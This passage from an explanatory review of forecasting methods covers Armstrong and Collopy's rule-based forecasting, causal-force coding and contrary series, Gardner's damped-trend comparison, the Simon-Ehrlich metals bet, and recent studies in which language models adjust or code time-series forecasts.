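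The researchers proved that the narrower question leads to more accurate forecasts when people make random errors and makes no difference when they are perfectly consistent. Its advantage is larger when people make more errors in using data the algorithm already has, and smaller when they make more errors in using their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

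*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025) examines how people use an algorithm's prediction when they can see it. The researchers suspected that people give the prediction the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. Getting people to adjust the prediction only for information the algorithm lacked reduced the error by 34 percent. Both studies support asking people to estimate only the effect of what they alone know. Neither shows how much it matters whether people see the forecast first.

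### AI agents that adjust forecasts

AI systems can now make the adjustments. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the travel company Trip.com. A forecasting model, TimesFM, first extrapolates the series. A language model then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on earlier mistakes, and proposes changes to the forecast.

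The researchers let the language model change the final forecast only through a few set operations, such as multiplying the figures for certain dates. It cannot alter past data or the original forecast. It must give evidence and a level of confidence for every change, and the system logs them. The researchers also instruct it to make no change if the original forecast already captures the event. The procedure is still revision, but it addresses double counting and poor records, two of the main objections to revision.

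Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. Over the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival, TimesFM had a MAPE of 263 percent because it missed the holiday drop in sales. Prophet, a statistical method that the researchers had supplied with holiday dates, had a MAPE of 156 percent. The AI agent's adjustments brought the MAPE down to 33 percent. The agent looked up daily sales from the previous year's festival and used them as its forecast. A fixed rule that copied the previous year's figures might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

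In a longer test covering 126 days and four holidays, the agent was the most accurate of the three on every holiday. Its MAPE for the whole period was 18.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for Prophet, but its average error in tickets was slightly larger than Prophet's. The published figures imply that Prophet's average error was about a quarter smaller than the agent's on the 106 ordinary days, when the agent mostly kept the TimesFM forecast.

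These holidays return every year, so the tests do not show how well an agent would handle a one-off event. The researchers also tested on two ordinary weeks whether the agent could learn from notes on its earlier errors. With the notes, its MAPE was slightly worse in one week (13.2 percent instead of 12.4) and better in the next (5.2 percent instead of 8.0).

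## Feeding expert knowledge into the method

The procedures that Armstrong and Collopy rank highest, rule-based forecasting and econometric models, use experts' knowledge before there is a forecast to change.

### How rule-based forecasting works

Collopy and Armstrong published the first full test of the method in 1992. To find rules, Collopy asked five forecasting researchers, including Armstrong, to think aloud while they forecast six series. One suggestion was to rely more on the latest value if the recent pattern looks suspicious. Collopy and Armstrong turned such advice and earlier research findings into 99 if-then rules and tuned the numbers in them on real series.

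The forecaster first codes 18 features of the series. Some are calculated, such as whether the long-run trend is statistically significant, and others are judged from a graph, such as whether the last value is unusual. The rest require domain knowledge, including whether the series grows by a steady amount or a steady percentage, and which way outside forces push it.

The rules then weight four simple extrapolations. The random walk assumes no trend. A straight line fitted to the whole record gives the long-run, or basic, trend. Holt's and Brown's exponential smoothing give the recent trend. The rules combine these into two models. The short-range model relies more on the latest value and the recent trend, and the long-range model gives more weight to the basic trend.

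Next, the rules damp the trend in the long-range model, shrinking it for more distant years. With a damping factor of 5 percent, a trend of 10,000 heaters a year becomes 9,500 in the second year and about 9,000 in the third. The rules damp the trend more when the series is erratic or the trend conflicts with the outside forces. Finally, they blend the two models, giving the long-range model more weight the further ahead the forecast goes.

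General Motors' sales are an example of how coding can improve a forecast. The record ended with a sharp drop in 1970. Collopy and Armstrong suspected from the graph that something unusual had happened, and learned that a strike had cost the company 20 percent of its annual sales. They corrected the last figure and coded it as unusual. The resulting forecast was more accurate than those from Holt's method and the other methods in the M-competition.

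### Causal forces and contrary series

Causal forces are an expert's judgment of the net direction in which outside factors push a series. The expert chooses one of six codes, which Armstrong and colleagues report usually takes less than a minute per series.

| Causal forces | Push if the past trend is up | Push if the past trend is down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales |
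| Decay | Down | Down | Production costs of computers |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventory relative to sales |
| Regressing | Towards a known average | Towards a known average | A player's batting average |
| Supporting | Up | Down | Real estate prices, perhaps |
| Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Exchange rates |

Ordinary extrapolation continues the past trend, so it in effect treats all forces as supporting. But in *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) coded annual series from the M-competition and found no supporting forces in the 79 series whose forces were clear.

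Suppose a series stands at 100 and has risen by 10 a year, but an expert codes its forces as decay. This is a contrary series, because the past trend and the forces point in opposite directions. A straight-line extrapolation gives 110 for next year and 160 for the sixth year. The simplest form of the contrary-series rule drops the trend, so its forecast is 100 for every year. If the series then falls by 2 a year to 88, the rule's forecast for the sixth year is 12 too high and the straight line's is 72 too high. If the old trend continues to 160, the straight line is right and the rule's forecast is 60 too low.

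The rule cannot forecast a fall, because the expert has given a direction without a size. The full system is less drastic than the simple rule. If both the basic and the recent trend conflict with the forces, the full system puts heavy weight on the random walk forecast and damps the remaining trend strongly. If only the recent trend conflicts, it relies mainly on the basic trend.

Armstrong and Collopy tested the simple rule on 20 contrary series from the M-competition. Compared with Holt's method, ignoring the trend lowered the median error (MdAPE) from 8.3 to 6.8 percent one year ahead and from 19.9 to 11.9 percent six years ahead. In four other data sets, the rule cut the error by about 17 percent on 943 short-range forecasts and 43 percent on 723 long-range ones.

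Most of this larger test involved little expert coding. Of the 943 short-range forecasts, 688 were for US Navy staffing, where the researchers treated every trend as contrary. Another 121 were for epidemics in China, where they identified contrary trends from a slowdown in the figures. The remaining 134 were for product sales and economic series whose forces they had coded, and the gains there were similar, at 18 and 20 percent. Only about a fifth of trends in economic data were contrary, so the researchers estimated the gain across all economic forecasts at less than 4 percent one year ahead and almost 9 percent six years ahead.

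Some series are subject to conflicting forces. Road deaths in Britain, for example, tended to rise with traffic and fall with better safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest forecasting traffic and deaths per kilometer separately, then multiplying the two. On British road data, this reduced error by 16 percent in the 150 forecasts where a preliminary test had favored splitting the series, but increased it by 42 percent in the 75 where the test had not. Multiplication compounds errors, so if both parts are 20 percent too high, the result is 44 percent too high.

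### How much the knowledge adds

Collopy and Armstrong tested the whole system on 90 annual series from the M-competition, in three batches. They first tuned the rules on 36 other series, and they retuned them between batches. The rules' median absolute percentage error was 13 percent lower than that of an equal-weights average one year ahead and 42 percent lower six years ahead.

An equal-weights average is the usual benchmark, but it was a weak one here for long-range forecasts. At six years, its median absolute percentage error was 20.7 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for a typical single method. The average also contained only extrapolations, so the test does not show whether the rules use an expert's knowledge better than averaging the expert's forecast with a statistical one would.

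To find out when the rules help, Collopy and Armstrong used the relative absolute error, a method's absolute error divided by that of the random walk forecast for the same series. In the heater example, the straight line missed by 15 thousand and the random walk missed by 5 thousand, so the straight line's relative absolute error is 3. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the random walk. The figures below are medians across series, with errors summed over six years before dividing.

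| Type of series | Number of series | Equal-weights average | Rule-based forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forces known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Causal forces unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Low variation around the trend | 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| High variation around the trend | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| No signs of instability | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| More than two signs of instability | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

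The first two rows suggest that the rules' whole advantage depends on knowing the causal forces. But series with known forces may be easier to forecast for other reasons, such as steadier trends. Collopy and Armstrong also made this comparison on all 126 series, most of which they had used to tune the rules.

A cleaner test changes the coding but keeps the series the same. Armstrong and Collopy took the 79 series with clear forces and ran the rules as if the forces were unknown. The six-year MdAPE rose from 12.28 to 14.34 percent, an increase of about 17 percent. The one-year MdAPE hardly changed (2.85 and 2.88 percent). For the 25 series with unclear forces, coding the forces made the six-year forecasts slightly worse.

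In the same study, about three quarters of the rules' improvement over equal weights came without causal forces. Across all 104 series, the six-year MdAPE was 19.6 percent for equal weights, 14.26 percent for the rules without causal forces and 12.53 percent with them. Some of the improvement without causal forces may still reflect judgment, because the researchers also coded features such as the form of growth. *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* describes a later version that used no domain knowledge. Its developers cut the rules to 64 and identified more of the features automatically for the M3-competition, a later contest with 3,003 series. Armstrong and colleagues report that this version was substantially more accurate than equal weights on annual series, but no better on quarterly and monthly ones.

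Collopy and Armstrong coded the features themselves, and in the last batch they agreed on the causal forces for 81 percent of the series they both coded. They sometimes knew little more about a series than a title such as "Company Data", so experts might have gained more from the method. But researchers had been studying the M-competition data for a decade, so the rules may suit those series unusually well. The coders may also have had a general idea of what happened after the records ended.

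### Gardner's challenge

A single statistical method was nearly as accurate as the rules. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, used Holt's method with one extra parameter that shrinks the trend each year. A computer fits this parameter to the past figures, so nobody has to code causal forces. The table gives the MdAPE on the same 90 series, averaged over the three batches.

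| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk forecast | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| Equal-weights average | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| Damped trend alone | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0% | 11.9% |

At six years, the damped trend achieved about two thirds of the rules' improvement over equal weights. Gardner concluded that it was hard to argue the rules were consistently more accurate, although they might be better in the long term. He could not test whether the differences were statistically significant because he did not have the rules' errors for each series. His method also involved a little judgment, because he looked at graphs and removed irrelevant early data from 16 of the 126 series, which improved accuracy slightly.

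One of the damped trend's worst failures was on the General Motors series, where it projected the decline before 1971 into the future, but sales grew rapidly. Excluding that series and one other reduced the damped trend's six-year MdAPE for the first batch of 18 series from 16.9 to 12.3 percent. The example supports using domain knowledge, but it also shows how much two series can affect the results.

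Gardner also compared his method with an automated rule-based system by Vokurka, Flores and Pearce (1996). After the system had produced a forecast, users could look at the graph and the system's choice of method, then override that choice. Their changes lowered the MdAPE over six years from 10.5 to 8.4 percent. The damped trend did better, at 7.8 percent.

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, raised a further objection to the contrary-series rule. The rule assumes that forecasters can predict a change in causal forces or recognize one when it happens. They must also decide how long a contrary trend has to last before they accept it as the new trend. He recommended running the damped trend first and using it as a benchmark for any subjective decision about causal forces.

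### The chromium forecast

Armstrong and Collopy illustrate the rules with a bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the price of any natural resource would not rise after adjusting for inflation. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted and chose a ten-year period and five metals whose prices had been rising: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon won. According to *Luck or Insight*, the combined real price of the five metals fell by 36 percent.

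Holt's method, applied to chromium prices up to 1980, forecast a steep rise. Armstrong and Collopy coded the causal forces as decay, because better prospecting, cheaper extraction and substitutes tend to lower the price of metals. The rule-based forecast rose at first, then fell as the long-run downward trend took over. The rule-based forecasts for the other four metals followed the same pattern.

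This example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. Monica Adya, a collaborator, prepared the forecasts with a version of the rules from 1997, when the winner was already known. The five metals are also far from independent tests, because they cover the same decade and a recession or a fall in energy costs can affect them all.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated Simon and Ehrlich's bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them. The 1980s were among Ehrlich's 15 worst periods. *Better lucky than good* (2022) likewise found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his portfolio carefully. *Luck or Insight* replies that Simon would have won 54.2 percent of the bets if prices were measured in hours of work. That may be a better measure of scarcity, but the chromium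 forecast was for the inflation-adjusted dollar price.

So decay was a less obvious code for metal prices than the example implies. Chromium may be the metal that decay fits worst. An analysis quoted in Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* found that the five prices are not much different from their 1900 levels, except perhaps for chromium, whose average price has been higher in recent decades than in the early 20th century. This doesn't settle whether the contrary-series rule works for metals. A proper test would use only the years when prices had recently been rising, and Kiel and colleagues did not separate those.

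### Econometric models

An econometric model requires more specific knowledge than a causal-force code, because the expert has to name the individual causes. Suppose a regression on the heater firm's data shows that a 1 percent price increase lowers sales by 1.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in household income raises them by 1 percent. If the firm plans to raise its price by 4 percent and expects incomes to rise by 2 percent, the model forecasts that sales will fall by 4 percent, from 130 thousand to about 125 thousand. An expert using causal forces would have to reduce these opposite effects to a single direction, or code them as unknown.

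Armstrong and Collopy regard this as the most structured of the five procedures. They expected it to be more accurate than rule-based forecasting when experts understand the causes well and can either forecast or control them. The heater firm sets its own price but has to forecast incomes. If it expected incomes to fall by 2 percent, the model's forecast would drop to about 120 thousand, so an error in the income forecast can make the model's forecast wrong even if the model is good. In their 1993 study, Armstrong and Collopy give other reasons for preferring causal forces. Experts may know that sales should grow without being able to list the causes, and collecting data on causes for thousands of products is expensive.

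The evidence for putting econometric models first is indirect. Armstrong and Collopy cite earlier summaries showing that these models are typically more accurate than the alternatives when large changes occur and the experts have good domain knowledge. They also cite Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies, in which models were more accurate than experts in 64 studies, equally accurate in 64 and less accurate in eight. Those studies compared forecasts across different cases, not for one series over time. For time series, Armstrong and Collopy had the impression that judgment is more accurate than econometric models over short periods. They knew of no direct test against rule-based forecasting.

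### Matching the procedure to the situation

Armstrong and Collopy combined these expectations into advice about which procedure to use, calling it partly speculative.

| Situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| Experts know little about the history of the series | The choice of procedure matters little |
| Past figures are very uncertain or unstable | Revise a judgment, combine forecasts or revise an extrapolation |
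| Experts know about large recent changes | Let unbiased experts adjust the estimate of the current level |
| Experts know the series well, and it has a significant trend and is stable | Use rule-based forecasting |
| The same, but with planned interventions and a contrary trend | Use an econometric model |

Contrary trends call for an econometric model even though rule-based forecasting has a rule for them. A likely reason is that the rule is mainly a warning to distrust the trend, whereas a model can estimate how far the series will move the other way.

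Armstrong and Collopy rank revision last, but they advise revising extrapolations when uncertainty is high because the more structured procedures lose their advantage in these conditions. Rules depend on patterns, and an erratic series has few. The rules then move towards an equal-weights average or the random walk forecast, so a simpler procedure should do about as well with less effort.

The 1992 results support this reasoning for combining forecasts, since equal weights did as well as the rules on the most variable and least stable series. That test did not include judgmental adjustment. Averaging is as simple as revising a forecast and leaves less room for bias, so the argument is not a reason to prefer revision.

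### Coded judgments from a language model

AI can now do the coding. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) started with forecasts from Chronos-2, a model trained on many time series and given only the past values of the series being forecast. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then rated the likely effect of each causal variable, such as expected electricity demand, on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It used the ratings to set the size of the change to the forecast. The ratings resemble causal forces, but no fixed rule converts them into numbers, and the procedure still revises a finished forecast.

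Coding alone had mixed effects. On five sets of electricity prices, rating the variables before choosing a change lowered the average squared error by 3.4 percent compared with choosing the change directly. But the average absolute error rose on three of the five. Squared error gives large misses more weight, so coding may have prevented some large errors while adding more small ones. In two longer-range tests, on electricity use and shop sales, coding increased the squared error.

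The larger gains came from learning from results. Once the actual values were available, the system generated four alternative sets of ratings and checked whether the original or one of the alternatives would have led to the best change. If the best set improved on Chronos-2, the system kept it as an example for later forecasts. With these examples, the squared error was 12.1 percent lower on average than with coding alone, and the complete system was more accurate than Chronos-2 on all seven data sets.

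Kwon and colleagues also gave the causal variables directly to Chronos-2 for two of the electricity data sets. For Nordic prices, this lowered the squared error from 25.1 to 15.9, compared with 19.7 for JudgeCast. For German prices, it lowered the error from 224 to 73, compared with 159 for JudgeCast. This fits Armstrong and Collopy's expectation that modelling the causes directly works best when good data on them are available. When Kwon and colleagues shifted one of the variables by 12 hours, so that it no longer matched the prices, JudgeCast was more accurate on both data sets.
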